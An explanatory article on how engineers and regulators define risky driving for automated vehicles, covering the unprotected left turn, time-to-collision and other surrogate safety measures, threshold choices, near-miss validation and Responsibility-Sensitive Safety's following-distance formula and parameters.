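# Why risky driving is hard to define by rules when other road users' behaviour is uncertain

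## What a definition of risky driving is for, and what makes it hard

In the engineering of automated vehicles, a definition of risky driving is a written test or formula that separates acceptable driving from dangerous driving. Human drivers learn to sense danger from experience and don't need a written definition. Engineers need one to build an automated driving system, the hardware and software that drives a vehicle without a human steering or braking, and authorities need one to approve it. Risk here means the chance of a harmful outcome combined with how bad that outcome would be. The chance is the harder part to estimate because it depends on what drivers, cyclists and pedestrians are about to do, which no sensor measures.

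Suppose a driverless car is waiting to turn left at a junction in a country that drives on the right. The light is green but there is no green arrow, so oncoming traffic has right of way (an "unprotected left turn"). An oncoming car is 60 metres from the point where the two paths cross, travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h. The driverless car needs five seconds to start from rest and clear the oncoming lane, and it blocks that lane for the last two. If the other driver holds speed, the oncoming car reaches the crossing point after four seconds and hits the driverless car. If the other driver brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, the oncoming car is still 10 metres short of that point when the lane clears, and it could stop before reaching it. Both cars' positions and speeds are the same in the two cases when the driverless car must decide whether to turn. Half a second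 later, the oncoming car's position differs between the cases by only 25 centimetres and its speed by only 1 metre per second.

Whether a turn is safe or ends in a crash depends on what the other driver intends to do next, and signals don't always make that clear. In a worked example from *DriveFoundry* (2026), a method for improving driving data and driving models together, a flash of the headlights may be a warning rather than an offer to give way. In another, the gap after the first car is no use if a second car follows closely. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a catalogue of 21 driving behaviours, gives the unprotected left turn the highest safety load because the vehicle must judge the oncoming gap, watch for people on the crossings and stay stable through the curve in one manoeuvre.

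The danger also depends on what the driverless car plans to do. Jha, Miao and colleagues (*Watch out for the risky actors*, 2021) measure the risk in a scene as the share of safe future paths that other road users take away. If an empty road offers Z₀ safe paths and the occupied road offers Z, the risk is (Z₀ − Z)/Z₀. They tried an approximation of this score in a simulation with seven vehicles. One vehicle that braked hard scored far below two others because the driverless car had already decided to change lanes.

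### How an automated driving system decides

Most descriptions divide the work into sensing, prediction and planning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one system in commercial service, in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a model that works out which objects are where. The same model then predicts how other road users will behave and generates candidate paths through space and time, called trajectories, for the vehicle. At the left turn, sensing measures the distance of 60 metres and the speed of 15 metres per second. Prediction guesses what will happen over the next five seconds, and planning uses that guess to decide whether to go or wait.

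The planner is the part of the system that chooses what the vehicle does next. A planner that engineers train, rather than program by hand, is called a policy. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) defines a policy as a mapping from each state of the world to a probability for each available action.

A definition of risk can reach the planner as a rule, a cost function or a reward function. A rule is a condition that a plan either meets or fails. For the left turn, *From Operational Design Domain to Action* gives the rule that the car should accept the gap only if the time to collision (TTC) with the oncoming vehicle is at least some threshold τ. TTC is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both kept their present course and speed. A cost function gives each candidate plan a number, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest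 number. For example, the function might add a large cost for a predicted collision to a small cost for every second of waiting. A reward function scores each step of a drive, and a learning system adjusts its policy to make the total score, G = R₁ + R₂ + …, as high as possible. As Knox and colleagues note, a reward is a cost with its sign reversed. The policy's overall score J is the expected value of G, which is its average over all the drives the policy might produce.

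The practical difference is that saved time never makes up for breaking a rule, whereas in a cost or reward function it can make up for almost anything if there is enough of it, depending on the weights.

### Four uses that pull apart

Engineers and regulators use definitions of risky driving to train a driving policy, veto a plan on the road, score a system in tests and regulate it. Waymo keeps its definitions for different uses separate. Its policy learns in simulation from rewards and penalties. On the road, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), an independent validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail. A third component, the Critic, grades the driving afterwards, because otherwise the driving model might be evaluating itself. The post doesn't give the formulas,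 but the separation makes sense because each use needs a definition with different properties.

Training needs a signal, preferably a frequent one, that tells better driving from worse. The simplest safety reward is a fixed penalty for a collision and zero otherwise. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this gives a near-collision the same score as a safe drive, and a scrape at walking pace the same penalty as striking a pedestrian at speed. They also found no industry standard that defines safety in a form a reward function could use. Richer signals have a different problem. Knox and colleagues advise designers to measure outcomes and leave the means to the learner, because a proxy for good driving stops tracking it once a learning system optimises hard for the proxy. For example, keeping a distance from other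 vehicles goes with careful driving in most traffic, but rewarding it could teach the car at the junction to wait at the line indefinitely.

A veto has to work in a fraction of a second, from live sensor data, before the outcome is known. It can miss a dangerous situation or flag a harmless one. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021), a review of measures of danger in traffic, uses a separate measure for each error. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous situations that the check flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it lets through. A check that flags every oncoming car has a sensitivity of one and a specificity of zero. That is tolerable for filtering a large set of recordings, where a finer check can follow, but a vehicle that used it as a veto could never turn left while another car was approaching.

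Tests are scored afterwards, when the scorer knows whether the oncoming driver slowed down. The same score cannot serve as a veto, because a veto must be decided before that is known. Tests also need an agreed threshold for passing, and Westhofen and colleagues note that the proper limit on time to collision may differ between a human driver and an automated one. Cruder scores are easy to collect but hard to interpret. California requires companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is a moment when the automation switches off or the human safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues object that this figure doesn't account for how difficult the driving was or what the safety driver averted. On the same route with the same software, a nervous safety driver who takes over often can lower the miles per disengagement and raise the miles per collision.

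Regulators want a figure or a standard that applies to every manufacturer and that the public can understand. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) proposes estimating total risk by multiplying, for each kind of situation, the probability of a crash by its consequences and by how often the situation arises, then adding up the results for all the situations in which the system may operate. An authority could compare that total with the record of human drivers, but it would not help a planner decide how to respond to one particular car 60 metres away.

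The rules that governments have written are looser. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. They require manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the approach in the earlier draft as a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence, rather than a single numerical pass mark. The British government considered a numerical target but left it out of its draft principles. Its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that crash statistics are not yet available when a minister must decide whether to authorise a vehicle, and that early fleets are too small to yield firm figures.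 The draft instead lists behaviours, including that a vehicle should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". An examiner can apply that standard as written, but a learning system cannot maximise it until somebody turns it into numbers, which brings back the problems of training.

### Risk and outcome

A driver who overtakes before a blind bend has driven recklessly, even if nobody is coming. Another driver may wait for a long clear view before pulling out and still collide with a car that shoots from a hidden driveway. Anyone who judges by results would wrongly call the first driver safe and the second reckless. Psychologists call this outcome bias. *The limits of the foreign language effect on decision-making* explains that it is an error because the person deciding did not know the outcome, so the outcome should not count in judging the decision. Drivers make the same mistake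 about themselves. According to *Assessing Willingness to Engage in Risky Driving Behaviour Using Naturalistic Driving Footage*, young drivers who take risks without a crash or penalty may wrongly learn that the behaviour is acceptable.

Repetition gives a learning system a partial defence. Because J averages over many drives, a policy that turns in front of oncoming cars will encounter some that do not slow down, and its score will fall. But if the simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the reckless turn looks safe however many times the system repeats it.

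Situations on the road repeat much less, as a crash at a left turn in 2022 illustrates. Cruise's own *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), filed with the American road safety regulator, describes what happened. A driverless Cruise car had begun its turn when another car approached at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the limit was 25 mph. The Cruise system predicted that the other driver would turn right, into its path, and braked hard in the middle of the junction to avoid a front-end collision. The other driver instead left the lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. Police put most of the fault on the other driver. Cruise maintained that its system had faced two risks and had chosen the one with less potential for a serious collision. It still changed the software, and concluded that the new version would have taken a different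 path and avoided the crash.

The other driver's lane made a right turn the natural guess. Whether braking was a bad decision depends on how often a speeding driver in a right-turn lane goes straight on, and a single crash can't show that. Cruise counted one such event in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, or about eight per million. One event is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 45 per million. Westhofen and colleagues recommend counting near misses as well as accidents, because accidents alone leave so small a sample. Near misses provide far more data, but counting them requires deciding how close a miss must be to qualify.

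### Three choices in every written definition

Whoever writes the definition has to choose a threshold. In the left-turn scene, the oncoming car is four seconds from the crossing point at its present speed. A rule that requires three and a half seconds permits the turn, and one that requires four and a half forbids it. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) criticises time-based measures because they are very sensitive to the threshold setting and because their risk estimates jump in steps while the danger grows smoothly.

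The four-second figure assumes that the other driver will keep a constant speed. Someone writing a rule could instead assume gentle braking, acceleration or the worst that is physically possible, or could assign a probability to each. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) plans for two possible futures in a simulated crossing, so that the automated car proceeds if the other car brakes and yields if it does not. This works while there is still room to yield. *Safety Challenges for Autonomous Vehicles in the Absence of Connectivity* (2020) analyses a left turn with a blocked view, at 4.5 metres per second, and finds that the turning car cannot be safe against the worst case even if it attempts an evasive manoeuvre.

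A definition of risky driving also has to settle how much delay to accept for how much safety. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that any movement adds some risk compared with standing still, but a vehicle that never moves is useless to its passengers. Regulators have begun to say which delays they consider normal. A British proposal of April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would clarify that waiting at an unprotected turn is normal interaction with traffic and does not breach the draft UN requirement on unreasonable disruption. But waiting can also be dangerous. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), a study of Tesla users, one driver described a car that waited through a clear gap in traffic and then suddenly tried to go as three cars came towards it.

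## Measuring danger by time and distance

Traffic engineers needed a definition of danger long before driverless cars existed. They wanted to find hazardous junctions without waiting for crashes, so they counted near misses, which required a scale for how near a miss was. *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger* (Hayward, 1972) proposed time to collision (TTC), the measure that the left-turn rule uses. TTC is the best known surrogate safety measure, a number that stands in for crash risk and can be calculated from positions and speeds. An automated vehicle's sensors supply positions and speeds many times a second, so the car can use the same formulas.

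### Four measures and what they assume

Consider one car following another. The gap between them is d, the follower's speed is v and the leader's speed is u. Then:

TTC = d / (v − u) when v is greater than u, and infinite otherwise.

Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) state in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* that the time-to-collision (TTC) formula assumes both cars keep their present speed and heading. Under that assumption, a follower that is no faster than the leader never closes the gap, so TTC is infinite however short the gap is.

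Time headway (THW) is the time the follower needs to cover the gap:

THW = d / v

Headway does not take the leader's speed into account, so it involves no prediction about the leader. *Assessing the Criticality of Longitudinal Driving Scenarios using Time Series Data* (2023) counts this as a weakness. At a given gap, headway is the same whether the leader is pulling away or slowing down. Headway is simple enough to use in law, though, and Westhofen and colleagues note that regulators in several countries use it in advice to drivers and as a threshold for fines.

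The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that would bring the follower down to the leader's speed just as the gap reaches zero. Braking at a rate a removes the speed difference while the gap shrinks by (v − u)²/2a. Setting that distance equal to d gives:

DRAC = (v − u)² / 2d

*Modeling and analysis of vehicle path dispersion at signalized intersections* notes that DRAC, like TTC, assumes the leader holds its speed. The DRAC formula also leaves out the follower's reaction time.

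Post-encroachment time (PET) applies to paths that cross. If one road user leaves the shared area at time t₁ and another enters it at t₂, then:

PET = t₂ − t₁

PET needs no assumption about motion because an observer measures both times, but its value isn't known until the encounter is over. In the left turn of the previous section, the gently braking driver is 10 metres short of the crossing point and moving at 5 metres per second when the driverless car clears the lane. If that driver then releases the brake, the PET is two seconds, but if the driver had never braked, the cars would have collided. Salah, Li and Wang (2026), in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*, therefore class observed PET as useful for monitoring a junction but not for warning anyone of the encounter in progress. Some variants predict the second arrival time, but according to Westhofen and colleagues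 they assume constant speed, so they lose PET's advantage of needing no assumption about motion.

All four formulas leave out how severe a collision would be. A TTC of 1.5 seconds can occur at walking pace or at motorway speed. The criticality index function in *Enhancing Mixed Traffic Flow with Platoon Control and Lane Management* partly corrects this by dividing the square of the follower's speed by the TTC, so the score rises quickly with speed.

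### Following, queuing and waiting to cross

If a car follows 10 metres behind another on a motorway, both at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the time to collision (TTC) is infinite and the required deceleration is zero, but the headway is only a third of a second. If the leader brakes hard and the follower later brakes equally hard, the follower covers an extra 30 metres for every second of delay, so a 10-metre gap is enough only for a driver who reacts within a third of a second. With a one-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the cars collide about 2.2 seconds after the leader starts braking. TTC is 3.1 seconds half a second into the braking and 1.2 seconds when the follower reacts. Headway shows the danger from the start because it doesn't depend on the leader's speed staying constant. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance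 company Mobileye, gives the gap needed if the leader brakes as hard as the rules allow for.

TTC can also overstate danger. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 6 metres per second and is 12 metres from the last vehicle, so its TTC is 2 seconds. Stopping in time requires a deceleration of only 1.5 metres per second squared. The driver is already braking at 1.8 and will stop 2 metres short of the queue. TTC still falls to 1.49 seconds when the car is 4 metres from the queue, then rises to infinity as the car stops. This ordinary stop therefore takes TTC below 1.5 seconds, which Salah and colleagues give as a common threshold.

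The error arises because the formula assumes at each instant that the car will keep its current speed, as if the driver were about to release the brake. Modified TTC accounts for acceleration, so it would be infinite here because the car stops before reaching the queue. But it assumes that the driver will keep braking. *Highway traffic data* (2019) describes earlier work that reduced false alarms by taking the driver's intention into account, using data such as turn and brake signals from the car's internal network. A car can get pedal data for its own driver this way, but for other cars it can detect only that the brake lights are on, which doesn't show how hard or for how long the other driver means to brake.

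A pedestrian standing at the kerb is a harder case. If the pedestrian stays still and the car keeps to its lane, they never touch, so TTC is undefined or, by convention, infinite. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that an infinite TTC can occur in a critical situation. Suppose a car is 30 metres away at 50 km/h. If the pedestrian steps out now, the car must brake at 3.2 metres per second squared, even with no reaction delay. If the pedestrian steps out a second later, it must brake at 6.0. After two seconds the car is about 2 metres away and no brakes could stop it in time. If the pedestrian waits, the car needs to do nothing, so the danger depends entirely on what the other person may do, as it does at the left turn.

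Researchers have corrected some of TTC's geometric faults. The formula above covers only motion along a lane, so it cannot identify a sideswipe. Behera and colleagues extended TTC to two dimensions for articulated lorries and tested the result in 30 simulated encounters. Their measures identified 14 of 15 sideswipe collisions, against 7 of 15 for the existing formulation. Salah and colleagues cite a finding that one-dimensional values can be off by about 20% even below 1.5 seconds, so such corrections matter at short range too. But a two-dimensional formula still extrapolates from present motion, so it cannot predict whether a person standing at the kerb will step into the road.

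### Choosing a threshold

All of these measures need a threshold, and researchers disagree widely about where to set it. For rear-end conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, *Insights into vehicle conflicts based on traffic flow dynamics* found that published TTC thresholds range from 0.5 to 6.0 seconds. An encounter with a TTC of 3 seconds would therefore count as a conflict under some of these thresholds but not others.

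One way to choose a threshold is to start from what drivers can do. The traditional justification for 1.5 seconds is that it approximates human reaction time. A warning has to come earlier because the driver must still brake after reacting. According to *Highway traffic data*, brake assistants in the United States must warn at 2.0 to 2.4 seconds at the latest, depending on the scenario.

Another way is to derive the threshold from observed traffic. Singh, Das and Ghosh (2024), in *Conflict-Based safety evaluations at unsignalized intersections using surrogate safety measures*, filmed five three-way junctions without traffic lights in Bhopal, India. They applied k-means clustering, which sorts values into a chosen number of groups, each centred on its average. The high-risk group of rear-end encounters had TTCs below 1.15 seconds. Salah and colleagues compare this figure with the 1.5 seconds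 in their own table and conclude that thresholds are specific to the site and the study. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the two thresholds differ by 3.5 metres.

Local driving habits may explain part of the difference. Singh and colleagues describe traffic in which motorcycles and auto-rickshaws do not keep to lanes and drivers often disregard priority, so close encounters may be more common there. The method also matters, because clustering always produces a most severe group, even where traffic is calm. The boundary therefore shows which encounters are unusual at that site, not how likely they are to end in a crash. *Assessment of the stopping for right-turning large vehicles policy in Nanjing* applied one clustering procedure to two groups of sites where large vehicles turn across pedestrians and cyclists. The reference TTC for a general conflict was 3.32 seconds in one group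 and 1.34 seconds in the other. The values for serious conflicts were much closer, at 0.59 and 0.48 seconds.

Measurement error can put a situation on the wrong side of any threshold the analyst sets. In slow traffic, a car 3 metres behind another and closing at 1 metre per second has a TTC of 3 seconds. If the measured closing speed is off by half a metre per second, the calculated TTC becomes 2 or 6 seconds. *HERMES* (2026), a system for predicting conflicts at junctions, warns that small errors in position can substantially change TTC, PET and DRAC. It cites evidence that automatically measured PET is generally more robust than TTC.

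There is more agreement about very low values of time to collision (TTC). *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao et al., 2025) argues that a TTC close to zero is a critical alarm, but that the meaning of values between 1.0 and 2.5 seconds is unclear. Many encounters with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, as the stop behind the queue would. A veto or training penalty based on a threshold in this range will therefore forbid or penalise a good deal of normal driving.

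### Harsh braking as a label for drivers

To identify risky human drivers, analysts often use an even simpler test, recording an event whenever a car brakes harder than a fixed threshold. This requires no information about anyone else on the road. According to *Smartphone-based Hard-braking Event Detection at Scale for Road Safety Services* (2022), programmes to change teenage drivers' behaviour have used such events, along with swerves and abrupt acceleration.

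The fixed thresholds differ more than tenfold. *Smartphone-Based Detection of Potentially Critical Cycling Manoeuvres for Proactive Cycling Safety Assessment* says about 5 metres per second squared is a common choice for motor vehicles. *Risky Driving Behavior Recognition Based on Vehicle Trajectory* describes a highway threshold of 0.3 g, or 2.9 metres per second squared, and objects that most such thresholds ignore changing traffic. *Investigating the Significant Individual Historical Factors of Driving Risk* counted a near-crash if deceleration passed 0.4 metres per second squared, if headway fell below 0.6 seconds or if brake pressure was high. Taken literally, 0.4 is less than a quarter of the braking in the queue example. *Dynamic road section risk identification model based on connected in-vehicle data* observes that different definitions give different numbers of near-crashes in the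 same recordings.

Sudweeks (2015), in *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms*, reports that most of these alarms were false in the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving in the United States with cameras and motion sensors. Analysts searched the data with about 20 thresholds and checked the resulting alarms on video. Only about 11,500 of more than 120,000 alarms were valid. They corresponded to 9,123 events, of which 68 were crashes, 760 were near-crashes and the rest were milder incidents.

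The threshold for longitudinal acceleration, which catches hard braking, had a false-alarm rate of 68%, compared with 83% for forward TTC and 98% for sudden steering. A single vehicle produced roughly 65,000 of the steering alarms, though, probably because its equipment was faulty. Sudweeks trained a classifier to screen the steering alarms, and it removed 42% of the false ones but also lost 19% of the near-crashes. A label based on hard braking alone would have missed about 60% of the events that the analysts confirmed.

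Even a valid alarm does not show who was at fault. A driver who stops hard for a child has braked well, while a motorist who drives 10 metres behind another car at 30 metres per second may go months without a harsh stop. Adjusting the threshold to each driver can help. *Near-Crash Identification in a Connected Vehicle Environment* compared fixed and driver-specific thresholds on recorded traffic and found that the driver-specific ones identified near-crashes more realistically. Driver-specific thresholds are an awkward standard for an authority, however, because the same manoeuvre could count as risky for one driver and normal for another.

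### Near misses and crashes

Crashes are too infrequent to show quickly whether a junction is dangerous. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), a junction with four crashes a year needs 25 years to accumulate 100, the number at which a count will usually fall within 20% of the true average. By then the traffic has changed, and perhaps the junction has too. Conflicts are encounters in which the road users risk colliding if neither changes course or speed. In the agency's study, they were about 20,000 times as common as crashes. If conflicts and crashes rose and fell together, a few days of observing conflicts could replace decades of crash records.

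Conflicts identified by time and distance predict crashes only loosely. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) simulated traffic at 83 urban junctions with traffic lights, counted the conflicts and compared them with crash histories from insurance claims. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)*, a summary of the project, reports that conflicts accounted for 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions (R² = 0.41), while models that used only average daily traffic volume accounted for 68%. The rank correlation between junctions ordered by conflicts and by crashes was 0.463, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The simulation covered only the morning peak and produced too few conflicts between crossing paths, such as left turns in front of oncoming traffic. The weak result may therefore be due as much to the simulated drivers as to the measures.

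Real braking data show a statistically clearer link with crashes, but its size differs widely between the two states studied. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared hard-braking rates from Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on road segments in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as reported crashes. Segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, in models that adjusted for road type, ramps and number of lanes. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the hard-braking rate corresponds to a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia and 1.4% higher in California. In the California model, a ramp on the segment multiplies the expected crash rate by about 3.5. The braking data came from a recent month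 while the crashes were spread over years, so the comparison can capture only lasting features of a road. The results support using hard braking to find dangerous roads, but they don't show whether a driver who brakes hard is dangerous.

Busy places also tend to have both more encounters and more crashes, which makes it harder to tell whether an indicator measures danger or just traffic. *Validation of surrogate measures of safety*, by Johnsson, Laureshyn and Dágostino, studied encounters between cyclists and motor vehicles. Both of its indicators were significantly related to the expected number of crashes, but it warns that the number of encounters alone may explain this. After accounting for that number, minimum TTC worked best with a threshold of 3 to 4 seconds, at least twice the usual 1.5 seconds. *A relative approach to the validation of surrogate measures of safety* (2021), by the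 same researchers, compared minimum TTC with PET at six junctions in Denmark and the Netherlands, and TTC again did better. The evidence in *HERMES* suggests that PET may be easier to measure accurately, but that doesn't make it a good guide to crashes.

Extreme value theory lets analysts estimate the probability of a collision from near misses. They fit a statistical curve to the most severe encounters and extend it to the point of collision. Salah and colleagues describe studies that did this with data from automated vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The estimate depends on the shape of the curve where there are almost no observations, and Li and colleagues object in *Simulating the Unseen* that the assumptions about that shape are strong and hard to verify.

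Defenders of the simple measures argue that these can be useful without predicting crash counts. The U.S. Department of Transportation argued that a surrogate needs only to get the relative differences between junction designs right, or perhaps just their order. Road agencies still use conflict studies to decide which places to rebuild first, and FHWA describes a general consensus that more conflicts can indicate a less safe site. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a learned risk score but acknowledges that the older measures take little computation, need no training data and have a clear physical meaning. After a crash, an engineer can recalculate TTC from the logged positions and speeds, and anyone who disputes the result can check each step.

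A badly chosen threshold also matters less when an agency is ranking junctions. If it uses 1.5 seconds where 1.15 would have been better, the count goes up at every junction, but the worst ones may well stay at the top of the list. For a car waiting to turn left, the decision depends on a single gap, so the same error can change whether it goes.

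## Worst-case rules and the assumptions behind them

Time to collision assumes that everyone will carry on as they are. A much stricter definition would call an action safe only if no crash could follow from it, whatever other road users did. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call this absolute safety and show that a car in traffic cannot achieve it. Their example is a car in the middle of a motorway with other cars close on every side. Any of these could crash into it at any moment, and it could do nothing to prevent that. The car could avoid such positions only by staying in the car park, because every motorway with more than two lanes leads to them.

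Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which the three Mobileye researchers propose instead, limits what a car has to expect from other road users. The car must be ready for the worst behaviour within those limits and may ignore anything beyond them. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives an extreme example of something the rules leave out, a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly. RSS also has a narrower aim, which is that a car following it should never cause a crash, though it may still be in one, and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others.

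Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care. They also wanted rules that allow a mathematical proof, since they doubted that any practical test mileage could show a car to be safe enough. They start from five informal rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on right of way if others fail to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see.
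5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Under the rule on right of way, for example, a driver with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction.

### The following distance and its proof

The rule about the car in front becomes a minimum gap:

d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The symbols are:

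- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ, the response time, which passes before the rear car starts to brake
- a, the hardest the rear car may accelerate during the response time
- b_min, the weakest braking the rear car may use after that
- b_max, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect from the front car

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last is the front car's braking distance, which the formula subtracts because the front car keeps moving while it brakes.

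When the gap falls below d_min, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at more than a. It must then brake at b_min or more. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains in plain language that the braking must continue until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too short.

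The proof begins with one episode of braking. In the worst case, the front car brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min. Because b_min is smaller than b_max, once the front car is slower it stays slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or once both have stopped. It is positive at the start, and the formula guarantees that it is positive at the end. If the front car brakes more gently, there is more room.

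Induction extends this to a drive of any length. The rear car sets off with a safe gap, and no collision can happen while the gap is safe, because it must become dangerous before it can reach zero. When it becomes dangerous, the proper response restores a safe gap or brings the car to a standstill without a collision. A stopped car moves again only when the gap is safe, so in both cases the same argument applies to the rest of the drive.

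Hasuo stresses that the test needs only present positions and speeds, so a computer can immediately answer a question about future safety. This makes RSS suitable for vetoing unsafe manoeuvres while a car is being driven. RSS also detects the danger of following 10 metres behind another car on a motorway, which TTC misses.

RSS treats sideways distance in a similar way. Two cars collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. If the sideways distance became unsafe last, a car closing in on its neighbour must stop drifting sideways. If the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, the car coming up from behind must brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are no collisions if everyone responds properly, a result they call "utopia".

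### Required gaps and the gaps people keep

Take two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of 1 second, may accelerate at up to 3 metres per second squared during that second, and then brakes at 4 or more. It covers 31.5 metres before braking, reaches 33 metres per second and needs another 136.1 metres to stop, which makes 167.6 metres in all. The required gap is that figure minus the front car's braking distance:

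| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Required gap | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 93 m | 3.1 |
| 8 m/s² | 111 m | 3.7 |
| 12 m/s² | 130 m | 4.3 |
| No limit | 168 m | 5.6 |

Drivers keep much shorter gaps. The usual German advice is a gap in metres equal to half the speed in km/h, which is 54 metres, or 1.8 seconds, at 108 km/h (30 metres per second). UDV, a German insurers' research group, filmed motorway traffic from drones for *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024). In the left lane of two-lane carriageways, 28% of gaps were shorter than one second (which would be 30 metres at 108 km/h) and more than 60% were shorter than two (60 metres). Even in the right lane, 23% were under two seconds.

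These habits don't show that short gaps are safe. According to UDV, insufficient distance accounted for 6,971 of the 23,190 driving errors that authorities recorded on German motorways in 2022. But an automated car that kept 111 metres would leave twice the recommended gap, while many drivers around it leave less than the recommended gap.

Much of the 111 metres comes from assumptions about the rear car. Its response time accounts for 30 metres, and the possibility that it is accelerating when the front car brakes adds another 25. The remaining 56 metres are needed because the rear car is required to brake only half as hard as the front car might. If it were required to brake at 6 metres per second squared or more, instead of 4, the gap would shrink from 111 to 66 metres.

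The acceleration term matters even more in town. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation of an open-source RSS library, gives an example at 50 km/h with a two-second response time. Allowing for acceleration of about 4 metres per second squared doubles the required gap from 40 to 80 metres, whereas German custom is 25 metres. Intel decided against dropping the term when no acceleration is planned, partly because a car rolling downhill can speed up unintentionally. It suggests instead assuming that the car accelerates only up to the speed limit.

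Values for the formula can also be chosen to match a customary rule. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applies RSS to drone recordings of German motorways, using values that include a response time of 0.6 seconds, own braking of 6 metres per second squared and front braking of 8. It deliberately sets the own-braking value so that the distance roughly matches the half-the-speedometer rule. At 30 metres per second, the resulting gap is 53 metres. The same formula gave 111 metres with different values, so the formula alone doesn't determine what distance is too close.

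### When an assumption fails

Suppose the rear car keeps a distance of 93 metres, which is enough if the front car brakes at no more than 6 metres per second squared, but the front car brakes at 8. If the rear car accelerates through its response time and then brakes at only 4, as the rules permit, it hits the stationary front car at about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h. The proof no longer covers this case, although the formula leaves some margin if the rear car can brake harder than the required minimum, since braking at 4.7 would have avoided the crash.

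Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the rear car cannot know exactly how well the front car can brake, so any value for b_max is a guess. A higher value makes the model more "sound", in their term, because fewer real events fall outside it. It also makes the car drive more cautiously, and if b_max has no limit, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They argue that regulators should set reasonable values, since these define what each driver may assume about the others. The values could differ between human and automated drivers and between dry, wet and icy roads.

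*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020), which explains RSS in practice, defends the limits by comparison with human drivers, who don't expect the car in front to brake like a racing car. It treats the parameters as a culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness that each society can tune. Intel's library offers starting values of 4 metres per second squared for the car's own braking and 8 for the car in front, based on a rule of thumb in German driving schools, but its documentation leaves all the values open for discussion or regulation.

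The RSS scheme also limits the car in front. Drivers may assume that others never brake harder than b_max, so they must not brake harder than that themselves. Intel notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 metres per second squared and questions whether limiting them to less is tolerable. A driver who stops for a child should presumably brake as hard as the car can, even if the driver behind has planned for gentler braking.

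### Who picks the numbers

The standards body IEEE has tried to get industry and governments to agree on which assumptions a vehicle must make. Its standard IEEE 2846-2022 covers "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour by other road users. An overview by the standard's working group (IEEE, 2022) defines this as behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence.

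The standard lists common driving situations and, for each, what a developer must consider about how others may move. For a vehicle ahead, the developer must consider how hard it may brake. If there is also a vehicle behind, the developer must consider how hard that vehicle may accelerate, how weakly it may brake and how slowly its driver may react. For vehicles alongside, the list includes sideways speed and acceleration. For people crossing the road, it includes how fast they may walk or run and how quickly they may change direction. The junction scenarios include drivers who ignore a signal, and a separate scenario covers road users hidden by a bus, a hill or a tree.

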